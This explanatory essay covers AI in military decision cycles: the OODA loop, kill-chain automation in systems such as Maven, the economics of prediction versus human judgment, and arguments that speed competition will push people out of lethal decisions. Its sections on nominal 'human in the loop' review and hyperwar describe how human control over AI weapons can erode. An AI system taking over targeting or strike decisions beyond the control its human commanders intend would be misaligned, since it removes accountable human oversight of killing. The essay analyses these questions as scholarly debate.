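# AI in the Military Decision Cycle and the Role Left to Humans in War

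## The military decision cycle and the parts of it that AI takes over

A military decision cycle is the sequence in which an armed force notices something, works out what it means, chooses a response and carries it out. The response changes the situation, and the sequence begins again. A ship's crew under missile attack completes it in seconds, while a government settling its aims in a war may need months. Machines have long helped with the first and last steps, with radar detecting targets and guided missiles striking them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now being used for the steps in between. Computer-vision models pick out vehicles in drone video, other programs combine reports from many sensors into one picture, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, draft plans for officers to choose from. Substitution means that AI does a step in place of a person, and the dispute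 over the human role in war is largely about how far it can and should go.

### Boyd's loop

The cycle is usually called the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide, act. The name comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In a fight, each side goes through its own loop. If one pilot reads the other's turn and responds before the other has caught up with the previous move, the slower pilot keeps reacting to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd called this operating inside the adversary's loop, and he expected it to produce doubt, disorder and finally panic.

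Most readers of Boyd concluded that the faster side wins. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff officially adopted this view in the 1990s, promising "OODA-loop dominance" in their policy document *Joint Vision 2010*. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, an edition of Boyd's lectures with commentary, consider this reading far too narrow. Boyd never drew the four-step circle now used to represent his theory, and his larger theme was adaptability, the ability of a person or organisation to notice that its understanding of the world is wrong and build a better one.

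Boyd's own diagram, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, is much more complicated than the circle. Observations feed into orientation, which combines new information with cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience and the person's analysis and synthesis. Orientation leads to a decision, which Boyd labelled a hypothesis, and then to an action, which he labelled a test. The results feed back into observation. Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", run directly from orientation to observation and to action. An experienced pilot often acts without a separate moment of deciding, and the pilot's existing beliefs affect what the pilot notices.

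In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a 1980s briefing reissued by two of his associates, Boyd (2026) called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, the German military term for the point of main effort, because it shapes the other three steps. An officer who is convinced that the attack will come from the north will read tanks in the south as a feint, and better cameras will only supply clearer pictures of the supposed feint. Boyd complained that the Pentagon responded to a string of command failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the botched hostage rescue in Iran, with more sensors, computers and satellites. He instead trusted commanders and subordinates who had shared enough experience to understand one another with few words. One of his examples was an Israeli general in the 1967 war who listened in on his subordinates' radio networks and discovered that one headquarters was forming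 an entirely false picture of the battle.

Boyd wanted speed, but he warned that rapid and varied action without harmony between the people acting leads to chaos on their own side. His associate Chuck Spinney, quoted in Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, distinguishes quickness from raw speed for a similar reason. Several opposing loops interact, and attention to absolute speed can mislead a commander.

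An American air strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003 shows the difference between the two readings. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts that someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a neighbourhood of the city at about 2 p.m. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. it had left a large crater at the target. Officers at the time thought the strike deserved medals. The loop had taken an hour, but Hussein was not there, and American soldiers captured him alive that December.

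Brown and Osinga report that critics fault Boyd for extending a lesson from dogfights to all of war by analogy, and for never testing it as a hypothesis. J. P. Storr, a British officer, denied that OODA loops exist, because a real headquarters makes many decisions at once on several levels. His description of headquarters seems right, and it leaves the loop useful mainly as a vocabulary. Describing what people and machines do during a strike requires a more concrete sequence.

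### One strike, step by step

That sequence is the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The phrase goes back to 1996, when, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the Air Force's chief of staff predicted that early in the next century the service would be able to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. General John Jumper then set the goal of striking newly discovered targets in under ten minutes.

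The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, distinguishes deliberate targeting, for targets that staff have time to include in a plan, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up too late to include. If a truck carrying a missile launcher leaves a warehouse and heads for a firing position, it is a dynamic target, and the staff may have only minutes to act.

Before a target can be struck, someone has to find it. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones filmed far more than analysts could watch, and nobody reviewed some of the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US military now uses its main AI-enabled system for combining data, finding targets and managing strikes. Maven's computer-vision models scan live video and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst then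 checks the label. Commanders have already decided which kinds of target matter and where the sensors should look, so the system may never mark a launcher outside those areas.

To fix the target, staff must positively identify it and locate it precisely enough to hit. They ask whether the vehicle is hostile, what type it is and, if they can tell, what its crew intends. Officers used to collect the radar track, the intercepted signal and the video from separate systems, sometimes as paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, recalled that 97 per cent of the time went on gathering the data and 3 per cent on analysing it. Software now overlays these sources on a single map. People still decide whether the evidence satisfies the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force.

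Operators once tracked the launcher truck by eye as it moved. If they lost it behind a building, they had to fix its position again and perhaps find it again. Vision models can now do much of this tracking. An officer still has to decide whether to use a drone on the launcher when another unit was counting on that drone.

The step that the doctrine calls "target" can take the longest. The staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, estimate the harm to civilians, check the no-strike list, and obtain approval. A Pentagon official told an audience in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* describes a demonstration in which three mouse clicks move a detection into the targeting workflow. The detection then passes to a tool that generates courses of action, the candidate plans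 from which a commander chooses. The software can also rank the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person with the necessary authority decides whether to accept the risk to civilians and gives any order to strike.

In the engage step, the order reaches whoever operates the weapon. Staff have traditionally sent it by radio or data link and made sure the crew understood it. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports an example from Palantir, which builds the Maven software. In that example, the system sent its message directly to the aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

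After a strike, analysts assess the damage. They used to wait for imagery from another system, but now the sensor feed appears on the same screen that was used to send the order. People decide whether the strike achieved its purpose and whether to strike again.

In real operations, staff run steps in parallel to save time, and an armed drone that spots its own target may complete several almost at once. Even so, in the example, software has taken over most of the work of establishing what is out there, while people still decide what matters, how certain they need to be, and who may be killed.

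### Prediction and judgment

Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, including information about the present. For example, estimating a 0.9 probability that a vehicle is a launcher is a prediction. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, such as how bad it would be to destroy a bus compared with letting a real launcher escape.

A little arithmetic shows how they combine. Let *p* be the probability that the truck is a launcher, *W* the harm of a wrongful strike and *M* the harm of missing a real launcher. Striking carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and holding fire carries *p* × *M*. Striking is the less harmful choice when

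*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold is 0.8, and a commander with a prediction of 0.7 should hold fire. If the missile may carry a nuclear warhead and a miss would be 99 times as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold drops to 0.01. The same prediction now points to the opposite action. Better sensors improve *p*. They do nothing to settle the ratio between *W* and *M*. (The sum leaves out the option of waiting for another look, which is often the best one, and the law of war forbids some strikes whatever the sum comes to.)

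A person can also set a confidence threshold in advance and let the machine act without a further human decision once its confidence passes that level. White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that the OODA loop is turning into this arrangement, which he calls "predict-act". The commander still judges, but hours or days earlier and without knowing the particular case. White would have commanders require near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less when defending against a fast attack. A reader's reply beneath the article objects, as Boyd might have, that a fused picture on a screen improves observation, which is a separate step from orientation. Orientation determines which predictions look plausible and which anomalies anyone notices, and a force that merges the two steps may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up.

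Prediction and judgment are also harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests. In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, Johnson expects the line between machines that predict and humans who judge to blur into a continuum. The ranking of aircraft in the launcher example already blurs it. Putting the nearest aircraft first assumes that minutes matter more than, say, a smaller warhead. Someone made that judgment, perhaps a programmer two years earlier, and the officer reading the list may mistake it for a fact about the aircraft.

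### Who is in the loop

AI enters the cycle through two kinds of system, which public debate often confuses. A decision-support system gives a person information or recommendations, which the person can accept or reject. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decision support from the physical control of weapons, such as missile guidance, and sorts its uses into awareness, planning and prediction, from mapping enemy forces to estimating a plan's chances of success. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that objections to one kind of system often fail against another. For example, the worry that officers defer too readily to recommendations does not apply to a weapon that makes none.

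A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless the person supervising it stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody is involved in the engagement after the weapon is activated. Weapons of this last kind predate the current excitement about AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself.

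The hardware often doesn't determine whether an operator must approve each target or only supervise. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final call on each target. The drone could work either way, and whoever writes the operating procedure decides which. Just Security adds that in future, autonomy may lie mainly in the network of software that feeds the weapon its targets, rather than in the weapon itself.

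This exposes a weakness in the phrase "human in the loop". Imagine that drones film 500 vehicles in a day. Software discards 480 of them, flags 20 as probable launchers, ranks the 20 and pairs each with an aircraft. An officer reviews the list, approves 18 strikes and rejects two. A human is in the loop for every strike, but most of the choices are made before the officer sees the list. The officer never sees the 480 discarded vehicles, doesn't choose the ranking and doesn't set the standard for what counts as a launcher. The officer can remove a target from the list but has no practical way to add one. If the officer also has only 20 seconds per target and no information except what the software displays, even the two rejections are little better than guesses. The pilot in Rozouvan's example has even less choice, because other people and their software have already settled on the target.

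A better test is whether a person's choice can change what happens. By this test, the officer in the example had a meaningful role in the two rejected strikes but not in discarding the 480 vehicles. Someone who approves whatever appears on the screen has no meaningful role, however many approvals they sign. The commander who set the priorities that morning may have had one without looking at a single vehicle. The choice must also be made for reasons, which requires some information and time, because an officer who rejected targets by tossing a coin would also change what happened. Meeting this test does not mean that a person's choices make things better.

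### Seconds, hours, days, months

How easily a person can pass the test depends a good deal on the length of the cycle, which in missile defence is a matter of seconds. White gives the Aegis system on warships, the Phalanx gun that serves as a ship's last defence, and Israel's Iron Dome as the extreme cases. Their software predicts where an incoming missile will be and fires automatically. The crew's real choices come earlier, when they decide whether to switch on the automatic mode and what it may shoot at.

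Strikes on targets like the launcher take minutes to hours, and part of that time is the weapon's flight, which faster decisions cannot shorten. Benitez points out that a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound needs about 20 minutes to cover 200 miles. Cutting half a minute of human review from such a strike saves very little time, whereas in missile defence half a minute may be longer than the whole engagement. Some newer missiles can also receive a new target in flight, which gives a person a second chance to decide.

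Campaign planning takes days. Staff assign aircraft to targets and compare courses of action, and AI systems already forecast, days ahead, where an enemy is likely to set up defensive positions. An officer has time to question a recommendation and ask for a plan the software did not offer, though tired staff may not do so.

Strategy concerns whether to fight, for what, and when to stop, and it takes months or longer. Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus of Lydia, who asked an oracle whether he should attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked without asking which empire, and the prediction came true when he destroyed his own. The researchers doubt that any system can remove the uncertainty from such questions, because an opponent's next move is partly like the next toss of a coin, which more data on past tosses does not reveal. *Automating the OODA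 loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that the spread of AI makes human involvement in strategic decisions more important.

These cycles sit inside one another. Strategy sets the priorities for a campaign, the campaign plan sets the targets, and an officer's orders set the limits within which an automatic gun fires. Analysts at JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for the study of air power, doubt that Boyd's loop scales up from a duel to a war in which many people work at different paces. Much of the human role depends on how those paces interact. People who have left the fastest cycle may still govern it from a slower one, or they may only be able to respond to what it has already caused, such as a sunk ship or a dead general.

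People hold roughly four views on the human role as AI takes over more of the decision cycle. Some expect human judgment to become more valuable as machines make prediction easier, because someone must still decide how to use the predictions. Others expect competition for speed to push people out of the cycle, because a force that waits for human decisions will lose to one that does not. A third group holds that killing must remain a human decision, even where a machine would decide faster or more accurately. A fourth expects machines to judge as well as predict, leaving people no role in war except to suffer its harms.

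## The view that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy intelligence officer, make the fullest case that AI will make people more important in war. They take a question from economics and ask how the value of the other ingredients of a decision changes when one becomes cheaper. Much of the other writing on military AI is about whether machines can replace soldiers and officers.

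### The argument from economics

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and match these with Boyd's observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They argue that machine learning has made only prediction cheaper. They count even translation and winning at the board game Go as prediction, and none of these achievements gives anyone a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

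Goldfarb and Lindsay think judgment complements prediction as butter complements bread. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. Similarly, an army that can make predictions cheaply will make many of them, and someone has to choose what to predict and what to do about each result. Data are also a complement, since machines can't predict without them. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), the longer version of the argument, adds that armies at war often have neither good data nor clear judgment. Companies that succeed with AI usually have both.

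Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue from history that when machines take over some military work, people's work shifts to other tasks. Engines and long-range guns took over much of the acting, and digital sensors and networks later took over much of the observing. Guided weapons let a small force do what once took mass bombing, but commanding such a force became more complicated, and headquarters grew. AI now relieves staff of some of the interpreting, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the work to shift to judgment. The Internet Governance Project finds the same pattern in the soldier's pack. It weighs about 45 kilograms, as it did for a Roman legionary, because soldiers have taken on more tasks as their equipment has become lighter. The project also points out that when tanks replaced horses, cavalrymen kept their jobs and moved to the new vehicles.

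Horses were indispensable for thousands of years before machines replaced them, so people's past role in judgment does not guarantee a future one. People kept that role because earlier machines could not exercise any judgment, and how well this history predicts the future depends on how long that limitation lasts.

### A ship's crew and an unidentified aircraft

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an aircraft that doesn't answer the radio. By the rule from the missile-launcher example, the crew should fire if *p*, now the probability that the aircraft is hostile, is above *W* / (*W* + *M*). Here *W* is the harm from firing on a harmless aircraft and *M* is the harm from not firing on an attacker.

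Near a busy civilian air route, the crew might set *W*, the harm of firing on a harmless aircraft, at 300 and *M*, the harm of not firing on a hostile one, at 100, in arbitrary units. The threshold for firing is then 0.75. If the software estimates *p*, the probability that the aircraft is hostile, at 0.6, holding fire carries an expected harm of 60 and firing carries 120, so they hold. A crew guarding a crowded troopship, with only small cargo planes as the harmless aircraft nearby, might swap the two values, which lowers the threshold to 0.25. With *p* still at 0.6, holding fire now carries an expected harm of 180 and firing carries 40, so they fire.

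This is the strength of the argument, but in the same example better prediction can also make judgment matter less. At *p* = 0.97 both crews fire, and at 0.05 both hold. Their different values lead to different orders only when *p* lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the old radar left 40 of every 100 aircraft in that range and a better one leaves three. The crew's values then decide three cases instead of 40.

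Goldfarb and Lindsay can answer that easier prediction also increases the number of cases. A fleet that classifies 10,000 aircraft instead of 100 still has 300 in the doubtful range. Extreme stakes also widen the range, as when one side of the comparison is a nuclear strike. Even if the crew is sure that an aircraft is hostile, it may be flying home, a warning may turn it back, or shooting it down may bring another country into the war. The formula includes all of these considerations in *M*, which someone has to work out.

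The formal economics supports this view only under certain conditions, which the comparison with bread and butter leaves out. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models a person choosing between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff they can discover only by thinking about it. A military example with invented numbers shows how the model works. A commander can hold her position, which is worth 6, or attack, which is worth 10 if it serves her purpose and 0 if it doesn't. The enemy is equally likely to be at a bridge or at a ford. For each place, there is an even chance that attacking there would serve her purpose, and she can find out only by thinking that case through.

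- With neither a forecast nor any thought, attacking is worth 5 on average, so she holds and gets 6.
- With a perfect forecast but no thought, she still gets 6. She knows the enemy is at the bridge but has no idea whether she wants to attack him there.
- With thought but no forecast, she attacks only if it would be right in both places, which happens one time in four. Her average is 7.
- With both, she attacks whenever it is right for the place where the enemy actually is. Her average is 8.

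So the forecast adds nothing without judgment and adds 1 with it. But thinking takes time, and once the model accounts for that, the result depends on how fast she thinks. If she is very slow, she doesn't bother to think, and the forecast is worthless. If she is somewhat faster, the forecast lets her spend her time on the one case that will arise, so prediction and judgment are complements. If she is fast enough to think through both places beforehand, further improvement in her judgment makes the forecast less valuable to her, so the two are substitutes.

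Agrawal and colleagues also find that both prediction and judgment lose value when there are many more situations than the machine can tell apart. People then fall back on a safe default. War seems to fit this description, and armies have many such defaults in their doctrine and standing orders. The economic case for human judgment is therefore strongest where AI can distinguish the situations that matter.

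### Four kinds of military task

Goldfarb and Lindsay think that what AI can do depends on whether a task comes with plenty of relevant data and whether people can state clearly what they want from it, so they don't claim that people will keep every job. Their 2020 essay names the four combinations of these conditions and gives a military example of each.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
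| **Clear judgment** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

Ordering spare parts is a good example of automation advantage, because an army has years of records on how often its trucks break down and nobody disputes that the trucks should run. Peacetime bureaucracy has already turned such tasks into forms and rules, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect many of these tasks to be fully automated.

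In intelligence work, data are abundant, but their meaning shifts with the mission. An analyst who spent a year tracking smugglers may have to use the same drone footage to judge whether a village supports the insurgents. Software can sort the footage, but people must keep checking that it is sorting for what the current mission requires. Strategy is even harder to automate, because a government deciding whether to accept a ceasefire has few comparable cases to learn from, and its ministers may disagree about what the war is for.

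The combination called automation risk is probably the most dangerous, because people using the system can mistake it for automation advantage. A weapon assigned to destroy enemy tanks has a clear goal. But if its makers trained it on too few pictures of tanks covered in mud and netting, it may fire with high confidence on tractors or on its own side. An enemy can also create this risk deliberately. During the Vietnam War, American forces used a computerised network of sensors, Igloo White, to direct air strikes on North Vietnamese supply routes, and the Vietnamese often fooled it with decoys. The goal remained clear, but the data became unreliable. Noticing such a change takes judgment, and the table includes no rule for doing so.

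### What the argument predicts for armies and wars

If a commander can state in advance what should follow from each prediction, one judgment can cover thousands of cases, and power becomes more centralized. But when the right response depends on local detail, the people on the spot have to judge. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to be mostly the case in war, so they expect more judgment throughout the ranks. They borrow the term "strategic corporal" from General Charles Krulak of the US Marines, who used it for junior leaders whose small decisions have large political effects. With AI, this corporal would have to read the prediction, question the data behind it, weigh the politics and reprogram the system when it encountered something unforeseen.

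In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson, a scholar of strategy at the University of Aberdeen, doubts that recruitment and training can give corporals the judgment they would need. He also warns that live feeds from the battlefield tempt senior commanders to run small engagements from afar, as "tactical generals", and that junior officers who never decide anything will be helpless when the enemy jams the link. Johnson draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complicated systems. Perrow argued that complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while systems with tightly connected parts need central control that can react before a fault spreads. A force run through AI may need both local improvisation and central control at once.

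Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack what an AI-equipped force depends on, by poisoning its data and making its judgments harder. For instance, enemies may place targets among civilians so that every strike causes disputes at home or between allies. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) argues that war partly reveals each side's resolve, or how much it is willing to suffer, and that a state that sends robots reveals nothing about its own. Its enemy may try to find out by killing civilians instead. Lindsay cites research in which militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

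The two scholars therefore conclude that wars with AI may be longer and less decisive, and they found some early support for this in Ukraine. In a shorter version of the argument, published in The National Interest as *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, they observed that AI was used mostly behind the lines, in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and logistics, and was helping Ukraine to hold out. They also argued that Russia's early failures came more from an insular leadership than from poor data, and better predictions are of little use to a leader nobody dares to contradict.

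The US attack on Iran in 2026 is a harder case for this view, whose proponents had expected more delay and confusion rather than faster operations. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, helped by Anthropic's language model Claude working inside the Maven system. In a reply republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay credited the speed to decades of practice in gathering intelligence, coordinating forces and assessing damage, and to the many people who keep the systems running. He thought permissive Israeli rules of engagement probably explained more civilian deaths in Gaza than excessive trust in Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, which would make the choice of those rules the decisive human judgment.

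His point about organisation is persuasive, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. An army may need thousands of skilled people to build and maintain a system that leaves very few of them anything to decide about a strike. Judgment may also become more important, in the sense of more valuable, without being used more, because an army in a hurry may go without the judgment that would have served it best.

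### Why success in business may not carry over to war

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) looks beyond the single decision to the society around it, and argues that the conditions that favour war are bad for AI. AI works well for online advertisers and taxi firms because peaceful institutions supply what it needs. Common standards make data comparable, courts enforce contracts, and a firm can settle on one goal, such as profit. War tends to break out where such institutions are weak or absent. The enemy lies, ministers and allies disagree about aims, and the fighting itself shows that at least one side has misjudged the other.

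Lindsay illustrates the point with the case of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys that the enemy could invalidate on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and the navy had flown programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix it. A nuclear exchange lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

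Lindsay then considers eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed as favourable to machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback and a situation that doesn't change quickly. War satisfies few of them well. Tolerance for error is the easiest to meet, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss, although they accept far less error in a hostage rescue. If AI speeds up war, as some expect, a stable situation will be even harder to find, and training data will become outdated sooner.

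Lindsay allows for exceptions, because no war is completely lawless and armies are themselves institutions whose drills, manuals and standard reports generate usable data. He expects AI to succeed where military work is most like office work, in supply, personnel, medicine and some kinds of intelligence. He also expects it to work well for authoritarian police, because a state that watches its own citizens has the data, control and stable goals that armies in battle lack.

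The institutional argument explains much, including why automatic missile defence works on a narrow, well-rehearsed problem while a general's job is hard to automate. But its list of conditions describes programs that learn one task from many labelled examples. Language models have broad background knowledge and can take on a task from a written instruction, so the lack of examples and the need for common sense are smaller obstacles than they were, though enemy deception and disagreement among ministers remain.

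### Johnson's case against machine inference

Johnson also concludes that AI makes people more important in war, but for a different reason. Goldfarb and Lindsay let AI take over prediction, which they equate with Boyd's orientation. Johnson thinks AI can't reliably do orientation in Boyd's fuller sense, and he doubts that it can even be a dependable complement to commanders in strategic decisions.

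His main reason is that war is non-linear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to their causes. A minor clash at a checkpoint may fade by evening or start a larger war, and the enemy reacts to every move. A system that generalises from past cases has little relevant data when no case repeats. Nuclear crises are the extreme example. There is almost no record of them, so developers would have to train a system on simulations, which would contain their own guesses about how a frightened government behaves.

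Johnson argues that people can use abduction, which means reasoning to the explanation that best fits the evidence. In 1983 a Soviet warning system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He based this on a general understanding of what a first strike would be for, not on anything in the sensor data.

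Johnson is right that a fixed goal can go out of date while a machine is still pursuing it. A program told to destroy as many launchers as possible may continue even when further strikes threaten a ceasefire. Some of his other claims are weaker. Non-linearity makes war unpredictable for people too, and generals have often been confident and wrong. His contrast between machines that generalise and humans who explain has also become less convincing since 2022, because language models now routinely look for the best explanation, for example when they trace a fault in a program. Tests, rather than definitions, should settle whether they do this well enough under wartime deception. Johnson himself limited his argument to AI built for narrow tasks, and conceded that a system with general intelligence could complete the whole loop without people.

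### Writing judgment down, or learning it from past choices

The main objection to this view is that a person may not have to exercise judgment at the moment of decision. A captain can set the threshold in advance at 0.75 near civilian air routes and 0.25 when guarding a troopship, and software can apply it to every aircraft. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this for clear-cut cases.

A machine could also infer the values from past decisions. If captains in similar waters regularly fired at a probability of 0.8 and held at 0.7, they were acting as if a wrongful shot were between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a missed attacker. Estimating that ratio is a prediction problem. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that working out payoffs is not a prediction problem, on the grounds that AI had no way to discover human preferences beyond simple experiments in closed settings. Since then, chatbot developers have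 routinely asked people which of two answers they prefer and trained models to predict the choice.

One reply is that the record covers only past events, so values inferred from years of routine patrols may be useless when a hijacked airliner or a defecting pilot who dares not use his radio approaches the ship. This supports the case for people less than it seems to, because the captain hasn't faced such a situation either. People can ask a superior what the government would want if there is time, but a well-designed system could be made to ask too.

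An enemy who works out that the ships hold fire when the estimated probability that an aircraft is hostile is below 0.75 can send a bomber along an airliner's route, at an airliner's height and speed, to keep the estimate at 0.7. Human crews can also be tricked, but if every ship runs the same software with the same threshold, a trick that works once will work on all of them until someone notices and changes the software or the threshold. Someone has to watch for such tricks, though it needn't be the person who approves each shot.

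Better learning does less to remove disagreement about aims than any other obstacle. Suppose half the captains in an allied fleet come from a country that sets the threshold at 0.25, and the other half from one that sets it at 0.75. A system trained on all their choices might settle on 0.5, a policy that neither government chose. More data would give a more precise measure of the disagreement without resolving it. The allies have to reach agreement or decide whose view prevails, and they need the authority to do so. Lindsay treats what is worth killing and dying for as the highest question of judgment, and his confidence in the human role seems justified for questions of this kind. That reasoning applies much more strongly to governments and senior commanders than to an officer checking targets on a screen, whose superiors may already have settled the aims.

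Lindsay has kept to his position since language models became capable. In 2023 he classed them as prediction because they produce text by statistical inference. That describes how they work accurately, but it weakens the distinction he needs between prediction and judgment. If a system predicts what a good commander would order, it has produced an order that people can carry out. In his 2026 article he relied on a different claim, that people have preferences, values and commitments and that AI systems intrinsically have none. But a lieutenant applying the rules of engagement is also supposed to act on somebody else's preferences. Whether the lieutenant or software makes the decision, an army needs it to fit those preferences and needs someone to answer for it.

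Recent writers are divided. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasting, but concludes that nobody can rely on it for judgment or expect it to end strategic surprise. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, is more worried about whether people will keep the judgment they have. Armed forces are adopting language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for intelligence analysis and battle management. She considers these agents a distinct and perhaps incurable threat to human judgment, because they move initiative and interpretation from people to software. An older program put a box around a truck in an image and left the analyst to interpret it. An agent may choose which reports to fetch, which contradictions to pursue and which to leave out of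 its summary, and each choice depends on a view of what matters.

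## The view that competition for speed pushes humans out

Some military writers expect fear of losing to a faster enemy to push people out of the decision cycle, even when commanders on both sides would rather keep them in it. For example, two navies facing each other across a strait might each want an officer to approve every shot. But if one navy lets its machines fire without waiting, the other may lose ships while its officers are still reading their screens.

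### Hyperwar, the singularity and agentic warfare

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. Hyperwar is war fought so fast by automated systems that human decisions are almost absent from the cycle. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) described the article's vignettes of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

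In a later book, Husain and Allen give two main reasons to expect it. The first is that people decide slowly and need rest, while copies of a program on cheap hardware can make thousands of decisions at once. The second is that machines can coordinate better. A small force can beat a large one if it gathers where the enemy cannot reinforce in time, strikes and scatters again. Software could organise this faster than any headquarters, and people would supply only "broad, high-level inputs".

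Some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had a similar idea. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reported that they expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind to follow. They were impressed when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the PLA held high-level seminars on what the match meant for command. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, quotes Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, who wrote that people would have to give up most decision-making power to "highly intelligent machines".

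Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, regards this prospect as a danger. He says armies have layers of command because nobody can direct a hundred units at once, and a commander usually directs three to five. Software could coordinate thousands of drones without those layers. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he pointed out that automatic missile defence is already a small area of war in which people cannot keep up. He expects it to grow over several decades until swarms fight along a whole front and people watch like coaches on the sideline. People might then still choose to start a war but be unable to stop it.

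Others expect the change much sooner. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, predicted that within a few years AI agents would work out responses to a crisis together in seconds. They compared this with Western decision cycles of 24 to 72 hours, and warned that a country which fell behind would never recover. Two of the three worked for Scale AI, which sells such systems to the Pentagon, and disclosed this in the article.

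James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College goes further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every cognitive task, to run the opening battles of wars after 2030. A first wave of cheap drones would fly in to be shot down, revealing where the enemy's weapons are, and a second wave would attack those weapons. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets lost 1,000 on the first target, a command program could reassign some of the remaining 9,000. Higher-level programs might move forces from another region or abandon the operation. Lacey thinks a side that slowed down to let a person intervene would lose its forces during the delay.

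### Faster and better are separate claims

These writers often combine two claims, that machines decide faster than people and that machines will decide better. Nobody disputes the first for tasks such as tracking an incoming missile. The argument from competition doesn't depend on the second, because an automatic gun that wastes some ammunition on false targets such as birds may still beat a careful crew that fires too late. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Scharre quotes, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals used machines that made faster but bad decisions.

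Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, make both claims. They see no inherent limit on machines' ability to command. Human intelligence, they argue, depends on a brain that tires, forgets and gets emotional, and they expect the difference between Einstein and the village idiot to look negligible beside advanced AI. They accuse sceptics of confusing "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". To settle the matter, they propose testing AI against human experts in simulated battles with a lot of uncertainty, but they would need to see perhaps decades of failed attempts before accepting that machines can't win. The test is fair, but that standard puts far more of the burden of proof on sceptics. A more cautious article in Military Strategy Magazine reports experiments at the same college that cast doubt on whether language models can plan campaigns and strategy in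 the near term.

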